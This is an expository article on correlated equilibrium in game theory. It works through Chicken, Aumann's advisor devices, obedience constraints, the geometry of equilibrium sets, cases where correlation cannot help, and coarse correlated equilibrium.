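# Correlated Equilibrium: How Shared Signals and Trusted Advice Change What Players Can Achieve

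## What can players achieve when they choose independently?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. The participants, or players, may be firms setting prices, states in an arms race or drivers on the same road. The most widely used tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of independently chosen strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The mathematician Robert Aumann generalised it in 1974 by introducing correlated equilibrium, in which players need not choose independently and may act on statistically linked signals, such as private recommendations from a common advisor. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, count more than 2,500 papers that cite Aumann's original article. Judging what linked signals add requires knowing what players can achieve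 without them.

### Games as tables

A game in table form has players, a list of actions for each player, and a numerical payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The model does not include time. Osborne (2004) explains in *Nash Equilibrium* that players choose "simultaneously" in the sense that nobody knows the others' choices when making their own, so two sealed bids written on different days count as simultaneous.

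The running example is Chicken. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, Bertrand Russell described two drivers speeding towards each other on a long straight road. Whoever swerves first becomes "an object of contempt", and if neither swerves, both die. Russell thought the governments of East and West were playing the same game with nuclear weapons. In the version below, two drivers, Row and Column, each choose to yield or drive on. The payoffs come from *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987), and each cell lists Row's payoff first.

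| | Column yields | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Row yields while Column drives on, Row gets 2 and Column gets 7. Both do well if both yield, and a crash is the worst outcome for each.

These numbers represent preferences, and only in special cases money. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, notes that a player's payoffs already include any concern for the other's welfare, so evidence of kindness does not count against the theory. The sizes of the numbers also matter because players will face gambles. The standard assumption is that a player ranks gambles by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of 7 or 0 is worth 3½, so a driver with these payoffs prefers that gamble to a sure 2. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number,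 or adding a constant to them all, changes none of these rankings, so the 0 for a crash means only that a crash is the worst outcome. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, describes experiments in which a significant fraction of people choose between lotteries in ways that no set of payoffs can explain under this assumption, though he keeps it, as most of the field does.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

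A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. In Chicken, if Column yields, Row does best to drive on, earning 7 instead of 6. If Column drives on, Row does best to yield, earning 2 instead of 0.

In some games, a player can choose the best action without predicting what the others will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects are held apart, and each either keeps quiet or informs on the other. In Osborne's version, each gets 2 if both keep quiet and 1 if both inform. If only one informs, the informer gets 3 and the other gets 0. Informing therefore earns one more point whatever the other suspect does. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative does better against everything the others might do, so keeping quiet is strictly dominated here. Chicken has no dominated action, because yielding is better if the other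 player drives on, and driving on is better if the other yields.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines this through "countering". One combination of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) offers an easier check, called an announcement test, which asks whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment.

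In two cells of the Chicken table, neither driver can gain by switching alone. When Row yields and Column drives on, switching would cut Row's payoff from 2 to 0 or Column's from 7 to 6. The same holds with the roles reversed. The crash fails this test because either driver could raise their payoff from 0 to 2 by yielding.

The cell in which both drivers yield is not an equilibrium either, and this matters most because its payoffs sum to 12, against 9 in either lopsided equilibrium. A driver who expects the other to yield gets 7 by driving on and only 6 by yielding. Agreeing beforehand to yield doesn't help, because the more firmly Row believes Column's promise, the more attractive driving on becomes. Holt and Roth make the general point about advice: if the advice to all the players is not an equilibrium, at least one of them would do better to ignore it while the rest comply. Such an agreement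 needs a court or some other outside force to enforce it, whereas an equilibrium agreement is self-enforcing.

This point about incentives does not settle how people behave. In January 1950 the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment at the Rand Corporation, to show that the Nash equilibrium might predict behaviour badly. Players often managed some cooperation in that experiment and in many later ones. Holt and Roth interpret this to mean that the cooperative outcome is possible but hard to maintain, which seems right for (6, 6) in Chicken too.

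The payoffs are symmetric, so nothing in the table indicates which of the two lopsided equilibria to choose, and therefore who should yield. Each driver prefers a different one by five points, and if both act on their preference, they crash.

### Letting chance decide

So far each driver has picked a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as yielding with probability 2/3 and driving on with probability 1/3. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. Nachbar distinguishes three ways to understand the probabilities, which are compatible. Players may roll dice, as a captain of the submarine USS Lapon reportedly did to keep the boat's sudden turns unpredictable. The probabilities may also be frequencies in a population where some drivers always yield and others never do. Or they may describe one player's uncertainty about what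 another has already decided to do.

Let q be the probability that Column yields. Row's expected payoffs are then:

- from yielding, 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q;
- from driving on, 7q + 0(1 − q) = 7q.

The two are equal when 2 + 4q = 7q, or q = 2/3. Row's only best response is to drive on when q is above 2/3 and to yield when q is below 2/3. When q is 2/3, every mixture of the two actions is a best response for Row, including yielding with probability 2/3. By symmetry, the same is true for Column when Row yields with probability 2/3. So it is a Nash equilibrium for both drivers to yield with probability 2/3, and each then expects 2 + 4 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67.

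The game has no other equilibria. If one driver uses a pure strategy, the other has a single best response, also pure, so the pair must be one of the two lopsided equilibria. If both mix, each must be indifferent between the two actions, which requires the 2/3 probability. Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017), in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, study the same table and find that the mixed equilibrium is the only symmetric one. They print its payoff as 4⅓, an arithmetic slip for 4⅔.

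Row's payoffs determine Column's probability, and Column's payoffs determine Row's, because a player mixes only when the actions in the mixture are equally good, and the other player's behaviour makes them so. Nachbar warns that swapping the two is a common error. The drivers also cannot do better by agreeing to yield more often. If both yielded with probability 3/4, each would expect about 5.06, which is more than 14/3. But against a driver who yields with that probability, driving on earns 5.25 and yielding earns 5, so both would abandon the agreement.

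Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among their actions. Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability one half. Nash also noted that in two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the same expected payoffs, but that this need not hold in general. In Chicken, for example, different equilibria give different payoffs.

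### The crash in the mixture

When the drivers randomise independently, the probability of any cell is the product of the two drivers' separate probabilities. In the mixed equilibrium that gives:

| | Column yields (2/3) | Column drives on (1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields (2/3)** | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| **Row drives on (1/3)** | 2/9 | 1/9 |

One meeting in nine ends in a crash. Changing the odds cannot eliminate crashes while leaving each driver some chance of driving on as the other yields. If Row yields with probability p and Column with probability q, they crash with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). This is zero only if one driver always yields, and that driver then never gets the 7. The drivers might want to take turns yielding and never crash, but they cannot do this by randomizing independently. If both lopsided cells have positive probability, both drivers must be mixing, so all four cells,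 including the crash, have positive probability.

Making the crash worse does not eliminate the risk either. If we replace each 0 in the table with −7, each driver yields with probability 9/10 in the new mixed equilibrium, so one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash. Each driver's expected payoff rises to 5.6 because the other driver yields more often. As the penalty grows, the probability of a crash keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

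Nachbar makes the same point about independence with the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to end up at the same place but disagree about which. If they toss one coin together and both follow it, they always meet, half the time at each place. If each tosses a separate coin, each still goes to either place half the time, but they miss each other in half of all cases. Each person's own behavior is the same under both arrangements, and only the correlation between their choices differs. A pair of independent strategies in a two-by-two game takes two numbers to describe, p and q, while an arbitrary distribution over the four cells takes three, so the independent distributions form only a surface inside the space of all distributions.

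### Three payoff points and a triangle

With Row's expected payoff on the horizontal axis and Column's on the vertical, Chicken's three Nash equilibria are the points (2, 7), (7, 2) and (14/3, 14/3). These points form a long, narrow triangle. Its longest side connects (2, 7) and (7, 2), and the payoffs sum to 9 everywhere along it. The third corner lies slightly to the upper right of that side, and its payoffs sum to 9⅓.

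Mathematicians call this triangle, including its interior, the convex hull of the three points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the drivers meet often and play different equilibria on different occasions, their long-run average payoffs lie in the triangle. For instance, alternating between the lopsided equilibria gives each driver an average of 4½. A pair of payoffs (x, y) is in the triangle if x + y ≥ 9, 7x + 8y ≤ 70 and 8x + 7y ≤ 70. When x and y are equal, the last two conditions mean that neither can exceed 14/3, so (5, 5) and (6, 6) are both outside the triangle.

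Drivers might not reach even the corners. Aumann asked why we should expect players to play a Nash equilibrium at all. Row plays Row's part only because Row believes Column will play the matching part, and Column does so because of what Column believes about Row. He thought many people would find this "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling", and even more puzzling when a game has several equilibria. Osborne answers that people who have played often against changing opponents know from experience what a typical opponent does.

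In Chicken, what drivers learn from experience depends on whether they can tell their roles apart. If drivers from a single crowd meet at random, with nothing to mark one as Row and the other as Column, the crowd settles at the mixed equilibrium, where some drivers still crash. When more than 2/3 of them yield, driving on pays better, so some switch and the share of yielders falls back towards 2/3. When fewer than 2/3 yield, yielding pays better and the share rises. If northbound drivers always meet southbound ones instead, play drifts to a lopsided equilibrium. For example, if southbound drivers yield slightly more than 2/3 of the time, northbound drivers learn to drive on, which gives southbound drivers even more reason to yield. The crashes eventually stop, but the side that yields gets 2 from every meeting.

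Neither group gets near (6, 6), partly because of the crashes. Removing the crash from the mixed equilibrium and scaling up the probabilities of the other three outcomes in proportion would give each driver an average of 5¼, a point outside the triangle. No pair of independent strategies can produce these probabilities, because they require Row's and Column's random choices to be linked.

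## How does a trusted advisor make better outcomes stable?

An advisor can link the two drivers' choices. Before each meeting, the advisor picks one cell of the Chicken table at random, using these probabilities:

| | Column yields | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Row drives on** | 1/3 | 0 |

The advisor then privately tells each driver only that driver's part of the chosen cell. If the draw is the top right cell, Row hears "yield" and Column hears "drive on". Both drivers know the probabilities, but neither knows what the other heard. Game theorists call such a source of signals a correlation device. The advisor cannot reward or punish the drivers, so the advice matters only if each driver finds it worth following.

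Suppose Row hears "yield". Two cells remain possible and they are equally likely, so Column has heard "yield" or "drive on" with probability 1/2 each. If Column obeys, Row expects:

- from yielding, ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4;
- from driving on, ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3½.

Row does better by obeying. If Row hears "drive on" instead, Row knows that Column has heard "yield", because the advisor never tells both to drive on. Driving on then earns 7 and yielding earns 6, so Row obeys again. The same reasoning applies to Column, and each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

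Every point in the triangle of Nash payoffs satisfies 7x + 8y ≤ 70, but at (5, 5) the left side is 75. The drivers therefore cannot get (5, 5) from any Nash equilibrium or by rotating among Nash equilibria. They still need no court to enforce it, because the distribution in the table is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that each player, told only their own part, does best to follow it if the others do.

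The drivers have to trust the advisor to draw the advice with the announced probabilities and to keep each driver's advice hidden from the other. They don't have to trust each other's goodwill, since following the advice is in each driver's own interest.

### The best advice for Chicken

Before hearing from this advisor, Row thinks Column will yield with probability 2/3, the threshold below which yielding gives Row a higher expected payoff. That probability falls to 1/2 if the advisor tells Row to yield, and rises to 1 if the advisor tells Row to drive on. Since 1/2 is below the threshold, the advisor could tell both players to yield somewhat more often and Row would still follow the advice.

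To find the advisor's best probabilities, let y be the probability that both drivers are told to yield, z the probability of each outcome in which only one is told to yield, and k the probability of a crash, so that y + 2z + k = 1. A driver who hears "yield" will obey if 6y + 2z ≥ 7y, or 2z ≥ y. A driver who hears "drive on" will obey if 7z ≥ 6z + 2k, or z ≥ 2k. Each driver's expected payoff is 6y + 9z, which equals 6 − 3z − 6k and so falls as z or k rises. Since 2z ≥ y requires z to be at least (1 − k)/4, the payoff can be at most 5.25 × (1 − k). The best choice is therefore k = 0, z = 1/4 and y = 1/2, which gives each driver 5.25. Amir and colleagues find the same device by drawing the region of all symmetric devices that satisfy the two conditions.

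This device is the mixed Nash equilibrium with the crash removed and the other outcomes' probabilities scaled up to sum to one. A driver who hears "yield" still thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium, and so is indifferent between obeying and not. A driver who hears "drive on" no longer faces the one-in-three risk of a crash. The definition of equilibrium allows ties, but the advisor could make obeying "yield" strictly better by moving a little probability from the cell where both yield to the cells where only one does, which would slightly lower the average payoff.

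Under this device, each driver yields 3/4 of the time, a rate that two drivers choosing independently could not sustain. A driver told to yield knows that the other is yielding with probability only 2/3, because whenever the advisor tells one driver to go, it tells the other to yield.

The advisor cannot recommend (6, 6) every time. A driver told to yield obeys only because the other may have been told to drive on, in which case disobeying would cause a crash. The condition 2z ≥ y therefore limits (6, 6) to half of all draws. If the crash payoff is −7 for each driver, the advisor can tell both to yield in 9 draws out of 11, and each driver expects about 5.73. The mixed equilibrium of that game gives 5.6, so the advisor improves payoffs by less than before, but still prevents the crashes that can happen in the mixed equilibrium.

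*Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) uses a variant in which both drivers get 3 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A driver who is told to yield but drives on gains 1 if the other yields and loses 1 if the other drives on. Drivers will therefore follow the advice only if the advisor recommends that both yield no more often than it recommends either outcome in which only one yields. The total payoff is highest when the advisor recommends each of these three outcomes a third of the time. The two payoffs then sum to 16/3 on average, compared with 4 in the mixed equilibrium and 5 in each equilibrium where only one driver yields.

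### Why the advice has to be private

The drivers could also toss a coin that both can see. On heads Row drives on and Column yields, and on tails they swap. Neither driver wants to deviate after the toss, since both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Each driver's expected payoff is 4½, slightly less than the 4⅔ of the mixed equilibrium, because they never both yield.

No other public signal would raise either driver above 4⅔ without taking the other below it. Everyone sees a public signal and knows that everyone else sees it. Once it has appeared, each player knows what the others know, and they face the original game. After each signal they must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of that game, or someone would want to change. Their overall expected payoffs are the averages of those equilibrium payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the signals, so they lie in the triangle. The drivers can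 reach any point in it with a suitable lottery.

Private advice avoids this limit because a driver told to yield doesn't know whether the other driver was also told to yield. A driver who knew that both had been told to yield would rather drive on, so if the advisor announced the chosen cell aloud, both drivers would drive on whenever it was (6, 6).

The arrangement breaks down even if only one player learns the other's advice. Suppose that under the equal-thirds device Column always finds out what Row has heard, and Row knows this. Column will drive on whenever Row has heard "yield", and yield whenever Row has heard "drive on". Row still does best to obey, but now gets 2 in two meetings out of three and 7 in the other, an average of 3⅔. Column averages 5⅓. The two payoffs sum to 9 instead of 10, the same total as in the lopsided equilibria.

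Sometimes a signal must be shared by some players and hidden from others. Kôno (2009), in *Noncooperative Game in Cooperation*, works through a three-player example from Aumann's 1974 article. Players 1 and 2 each choose between two actions, and Player 3 chooses left, middle or right. If Player 3 chooses middle, everyone gets 2 when the other two match and nothing when they don't. Left pays Player 3 3 if both others take their first action, and right pays Player 3 3 if both take their second. Players 1 and 2 toss a coin together and use the result to choose matching actions, while Player 3, who does not see it, plays middle. Player 3 is then certain to get 2, and would expect only 1½ from left or right. If Player 3 saw the coin, Player 3 would choose left or right accordingly and get 3, and the other two would get nothing. If Players 1 and 2 tossed separate coins, they would match only half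 the time and everyone would average 1.

### Aumann's definition

Aumann's 1974 definition has no advisor in it. He added to the game a set of "states of the world", which stand for everything that the players might observe before acting. The extended game runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a state from a known probability distribution.
2. Each player learns something about the state. Formally, each player has a partition, a division of the states into groups, and learns only which group contains the actual state.
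3. Each player chooses an action in the original game and receives the original payoffs, which do not depend on the state.

A correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of an extended version of the original game. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, describes the extension as an initial signalling phase.

The equal-thirds device was originally a chance mechanism of this kind. It has three states, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3. Row learns only whether the state is A, and drives on if it is and yields otherwise. Column learns only whether it is C, and does the same. In state B both yield, but Row cannot tell B from C and Column cannot tell B from A, so neither driver knows when both are yielding.

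According to Kôno, the 1974 article already contains the Chicken table with this mechanism, though Aumann gave no proof there that it works. It also contains a game that adds a middle row and a middle column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The new actions remove the lopsided equilibria of Chicken. When Column plays right, for instance, Row now does better with middle, which gives a payoff of 3, than with top, which gives 2. Forges and Ray list the three remaining Nash equilibria, in which each player gets 4, 14/3 and 56/23 (about 2.43) respectively. The same three-state mechanism, with the players using only the corner actions, still gives each of them 5, so both do better with it than in any Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, by contrast, one driver gets 7 in a lopsided equilibrium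 and might see no reason to want an advisor.

Forges and Ray point out that Aumann's main aim in the article was to study players who base their choices on events whose probabilities they disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Correlated signals with agreed probabilities were a special case, and Aumann did not name the resulting equilibrium. The name came from Robert Rosenthal, whose *Correlated Equilibria in Some Classes of Two-Person Games* circulated as a working paper in June 1973 and appeared in a journal in 1974. Rosenthal was looking for classes of games in which correlation improves on Nash equilibrium, a question Aumann's examples had suggested.

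Under Aumann's definition, following the signals is an equilibrium, but seldom the only one. Kôno proves that every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium of the extended game whatever the signals are, because players who expect each other to ignore the signals have no reason to use them. He also finds equilibria in which the drivers use the signals perversely. With the equal-thirds device, for example, drivers could yield whenever they hear "drive on", and yield only one time in three when they hear "yield". If both do this, neither gains by switching, and each averages 4 2/9, less than in the mixed equilibrium. An advisor therefore also needs the drivers to expect each other to take the advice at face value.

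### Why plain recommendations are enough

An advisor looking for the best result needs to consider only schemes that recommend an action to each player, such as "yield" or "drive on". Signals could be much richer. Players might observe the weather, rumours or long coded messages, and each could learn a great deal about what the others know. But players can reach any result that some set of signals makes possible when each hears only a recommended action.

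To prove this we need the obedience constraints, the inequalities that make advice worth following. Take two players. Let p(r, c) be the probability that the advisor draws action r for Row and c for Column, and let u(r, c) be Row's payoff. Row, told to play r, does not know c, but can work out how likely each c is by dividing p(r, c) by the total probability of hearing r. Obeying must be at least as good on average as any other action r′. Aumann wrote out this comparison in 1987 and multiplied both sides by the probability of hearing r, which removes the division and leaves:

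Σ p(r, c) × [u(r, c) − u(r′, c)] ≥ 0, summing over all of Column's actions c.

There is one such inequality for every pair of actions r and r′. Column has a matching set, in which the sum runs over Row's actions and the payoffs are Column's. With more than two players, c stands for a combination of everyone else's actions. Chicken has four inequalities, two for each driver. In the symmetric case they reduce to the conditions 2z ≥ y and z ≥ 2k above. For an action that the advisor never recommends, every term is zero and the inequality holds automatically.

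Oyama (2023), in *Correlated Equilibrium*, gives a short proof, which goes as follows when players do not also randomise privately. Start from any equilibrium with any signals. Let q(s, t) be the probability that Row sees signal s and Column sees t, and let C(t) be the action that Column takes after t. Suppose that Row plays r after seeing s. Since this is an equilibrium, r must be at least as good for Row as any other action r′:

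Σ q(s, t) × [u(r, C(t)) − u(r′, C(t))] ≥ 0, summing over all of Column's signals t.

Several signals may lead Row to play r. Adding up the inequalities for all of them gives the obedience constraint for r and r′, because the signal pairs that lead to r and c have total probability p(r, c). The players will therefore be willing to obey an advisor who draws the signals, works out what each player would do, and tells each player only their own action. Conversely, if p satisfies the obedience constraints, the recommendations can themselves serve as the signals.

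The argument works because withholding information removes opportunities to deviate. A player who knows only the recommendation can disobey it in a few simple ways, such as always playing r′ when told r. All of these were also available when the player knew more, and none raised the player's expected payoff, so none does now. Economists call results of this type revelation principles, and the version with plain recommendations is the canonical form of correlated equilibrium.

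Sorin credits Aumann with proving this result after introducing the concept, while Forges and Ray state that it is not in the 1974 article. The evidence favours Forges and Ray. In a 1987 paper, Aumann thanked Lloyd Shapley for a conversation "a decade back" that had shown him the two definitions were equivalent, and by 1978 Moulin and Vial were already describing the result as known and easy to check. Bach and Perea (2020), cited by Forges and Ray, caution that the two forms produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities, but players may hold different beliefs when they act, since someone who hears only "yield" averages over several situations that richer signals would have distinguished. Aumann also proved in the 1987 paper that correlated equilibrium can arise without any advisor, from rational players with shared prior beliefs.

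### The shape of the set

The obedience constraints are linear because each one involves a sum of unknown probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed difference between two payoffs. Each constraint cuts the space of all distributions along a flat surface and keeps one side. Since there are finitely many constraints, the distributions that satisfy them all form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Finding the best correlated equilibrium for a given goal is then a linear programme, which is routine to solve.

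The set of correlated equilibria is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also one. For example, a public coin toss could decide which of two private devices the advisor uses, and the players would obey either one. Nash equilibria don't generally have this property. In Chicken, a visible coin toss can choose between the two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other drives straight, but no pair of independent strategies can reproduce the resulting even mixture.

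Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. If the players choose independently, p(r, c) is the probability of r times the probability of c. Hearing r then gives Row no information about Column's choice, so the obedience constraint only requires r to be a best response to Column's mixture, which is the definition of Nash equilibrium. Nash's existence theorem therefore guarantees that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Schmeidler (1989) and Nau and McCardle (1990) gave elementary proofs of this result that use only the linear constraints.

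In games with two players and two actions each, the corners of the set follow very easily from the Nash equilibria, as Peeters and Potters (1999), in *Correlated Equilibria in two-by-two Bimatrix Games*, found. Chicken has five:

| Corner | Both yield | Only Row yields | Only Column yields | Crash | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row always yields | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 7 |
| Column always yields | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7, 2 |
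| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4⅔, 4⅔ |
| Best symmetric device | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5¼, 5¼ |
| Worst symmetric device | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6, 3.6 |

All other correlated equilibria of Chicken are weighted averages of these five. The equal-thirds device, for example, puts weight 2/3 on the best symmetric device and 1/6 on each lopsided equilibrium. An advisor cannot raise social welfare, the average of the players' expected payoffs, above 5¼ by favouring one driver, because welfare is highest at one of the five equilibria in the table and none of them exceeds 5¼.

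The last row shows that stable advice can be bad. A driver who hears "yield" from the worst device knows that the other has heard "drive on", and obeys to avoid a crash. A driver who hears "drive on" expects the other to yield with probability 2/3 and has no reason to disobey. One meeting in five ends in a crash. Both drivers would be better off in the mixed equilibrium, but one driver can't bring it about by ignoring the advice while the other still follows it.

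In Chicken, all three Nash equilibria are corners of the set of correlated equilibria. A result of Evangelista and Raghavan (1996) implies that the same is true of every two-player game with finitely many Nash equilibria. It need not be true of payoffs. The payoffs of Chicken's correlated equilibria fill a four-sided region, and the mixed equilibrium's payoffs lie inside it, between those of the best and worst devices. Evangelista and Raghavan give an example of a game in which no Nash equilibrium payoff is a corner of the payoff region.

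With three or more players, even the first pattern can fail. Suppose n players have two actions each. There are at most 2n obedience constraints, so a corner can give positive probability to at most 2n + 1 cells. If all the players randomise, a Nash equilibrium gives positive probability to all 2ⁿ cells. With two players that is 4 cells, within the limit of 5, but with three players it is 8 cells, above the limit of 7, so the equilibrium cannot be a corner. Rudov and colleagues extend this to games with any number of actions and prove that, outside exceptional cases, a Nash equilibrium is a corner only if at most two players randomise.

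## When does private advice help, and when does it change nothing?

Advice works in Chicken because a driver who hears "yield" has reason to fear a crash. In many other games, no advisor can give players a reason to accept anything better than a Nash equilibrium. The obstacle varies with the game, and in some games players can overcome it by committing to follow the advice before they hear it.

### Advice that nobody would follow

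In the Prisoner's Dilemma, informing earns a suspect one more point than keeping quiet, whatever the other suspect does. Nothing the advisor reveals or hides about the other suspect changes that. In the obedience constraint for "keep quiet", every payoff difference is −1, so the constraint holds only if the advisor never recommends keeping quiet. The only correlated equilibrium is for both to inform, although both would prefer the (2, 2) they would get if both kept quiet. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) states the general rule that a strictly dominated action has probability zero in every correlated equilibrium.

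### When one player's gain is the other's loss

Private advice also changes nothing in Matching Pennies, even though neither player has a dominated action. Row wants the pennies to match. HT means that Row plays heads and Column plays tails, and the other outcomes follow the same notation.

- Row obeys "heads" only if HH is at least as likely as HT.
- Column obeys "tails" only if HT is at least as likely as TT.
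- Row obeys "tails" only if TT is at least as likely as TH.
- Column obeys "heads" only if TH is at least as likely as HH.

The chain ends where it began, so all four outcomes must have probability 1/4, exactly as if each player had tossed a separate coin.

A two-person zero-sum game can have many correlated equilibria, but each player's average payoff is the same in all of them. Row has a mixed strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, and Column has one that prevents Row from averaging more. Row can always ignore the advisor and use the guaranteeing strategy, so in equilibrium, following the advice must give Row at least the value. Column can also ignore the advisor, so Row can't average more than the value. Row therefore gets exactly the value, which Seven (2026) also proves in *Correlated optimin*.

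The argument works only with two players. Suppose we add a bystander to Chicken who has no choices and pays the drivers whatever they win. The three payoffs then always sum to zero, but the advisor still helps the drivers.

### Games that are zero-sum in disguise

A player's payoffs enter the obedience constraints only as differences between two actions, with the other player's action held fixed. We can therefore add to Row's payoffs any amount that depends only on Column's action, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing which advice Row will follow. Some games that don't look like contests become zero-sum after such changes.

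The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of them. In Osborne's version, informing adds 1 to a suspect's own payoff and takes 2 from the other's. This loss doesn't affect the other suspect's choice, so we can change it from 2 to 1. Informing then moves one point from the other suspect to the informer.

A game is strategically zero-sum if there is a zero-sum game with the same strategies in which each player, against any strategy of the other, ranks their options as in the original game (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016, *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*). A Nash equilibrium is completely mixed if every player uses every action with positive probability. Moulin and Vial (1978) named the class in *Strategically zero-sum games* and proved that it contains exactly the games in which no completely mixed Nash equilibrium can be improved upon by a broad family of correlation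 schemes that includes Aumann's.

Payoffs in such a game can still differ between equilibria, because the added amounts vary with the other player's action. Moulin and Vial showed that one Nash equilibrium is at least as good for both players as any other. An advisor cannot improve on it, because every correlated equilibrium has a matching Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs, in which the players choose independently and play each action as often as the correlated equilibrium recommends it.

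Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, provide a quick test. A game passes if some positive multiple of Row's payoff table can be added to Column's to give a table in which each entry is a number for its row plus a number for its column. A two-by-two table has this form when its two diagonals have equal sums. Chicken fails because, in both players' tables, the diagonal from "both yield" to the crash sums to 6 and the other diagonal sums to 9, so the combined table's diagonals have unequal sums for every positive multiple.

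### Markets with a single peak

In Cournot competition, firms choose at the same time how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms produce at no cost, each can make up to 6 units, and the price is 12 minus total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If each made 3 units, each would earn 18, but either could then earn 20¼ by raising its own output to 4½.

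An advisor cannot help the firms restrain their output. A firm's best output is 6 minus half of what it expects its rival to make, so its expectation must change by 2 units for its best output to change by 1. If the advisor's recommendations to Firm 1 varied over a range of 1 unit, those to Firm 2 would have to vary by at least 2, and by the same reasoning those to Firm 1 would have to vary by at least 4. Each range would have to be at least double the other, which is possible only if both are zero. Liu proved in 1996 that a Cournot market with linear demand and constant marginal costs has a unique correlated equilibrium, for any number of firms.

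Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, found a more general reason why private advice can change nothing. A potential is a single function that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. If each player chooses from a continuous, closed and bounded range, and the potential is smooth and strictly concave, so that it has one peak, then the only correlated equilibrium is for all players to choose their actions at that peak.

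Ui (2007) shows why in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*. Suppose an advisor sometimes recommends something other than the peak of the potential, and each player considers shifting every recommendation slightly towards their own action at the peak. If everyone did this, the potential would rise. For small changes, that rise is the sum of what each player would gain by shifting alone, so at least one player gains on average by disobeying. Ui also proves uniqueness for some games without a potential. It holds if, between any two combinations of actions, the players' marginal payoffs fall on balance in the direction of the move.

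Having a potential is not enough to ensure that private advice changes nothing. Chicken has a potential, which is 0 if both drivers yield, 1 if only one does, and −1 if they crash. It peaks at the two outcomes where only one driver yields. A driver can choose something between "yield" and "drive on" only by randomising, and if both drivers randomise evenly, the average potential is only ¼.

### Committing before the advice arrives

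These results rule out gains in some of the standard models of economics, and Forges and Ray present that failure as the motive for a weaker concept, which Moulin and Vial also proposed in 1978. Their example is this game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top is better than bottom for Row whatever Column plays, so Row never follows advice to play bottom. Once Column knows this, left is always better for Column than centre or right, and Row then does best with top. The only correlated equilibrium is top and left, which gives each player a payoff of 3.

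Suppose a device picks one of the three cells on the diagonal, each with probability 1/3. Each player would average (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. This fails as private advice because when Row hears "bottom", she knows that Column has heard "right", so she would switch to top and get 4 instead of 2.

The device works if the players must decide whether to accept it before they hear its advice. If Column accepts, Column is equally likely to play each column. Row then expects 4 from accepting, compared with 8/3 from opting out and playing top or middle, or 1 from opting out and playing bottom. Row accepts, and so does Column for the same reason. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player would rather opt out and play a fixed action if the others accept the device.

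In symbols, the condition on Row is:

Σ p(r, c) × [u(r, c) − u(r′, c)] ≥ 0, summing over all r and all c,

for every fixed action r′. This is the sum of Row's obedience constraints for r′ over every recommendation r, so every correlated equilibrium passes. The converse fails because a loss after one recommendation can hide a gain after another. Always playing top would gain Row 2 when the device picks bottom, but cost 6 when it picks middle.

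When each player has only two actions, as in Chicken, this kind of commitment adds nothing. "Always drive on" differs from obeying only when the advice is "yield", so the condition that makes always driving on unprofitable is the same as the obedience constraint for "yield".

Under the weaker concept, something must hold players to their acceptance. In one draw out of three, Row gets 2 and would want to leave on learning the draw. A contract could prevent that, as could a machine that plays for both players. This arrangement is therefore less self-enforcing than Aumann's, but it still requires less than a court that could impose any outcome, since each player joins voluntarily.

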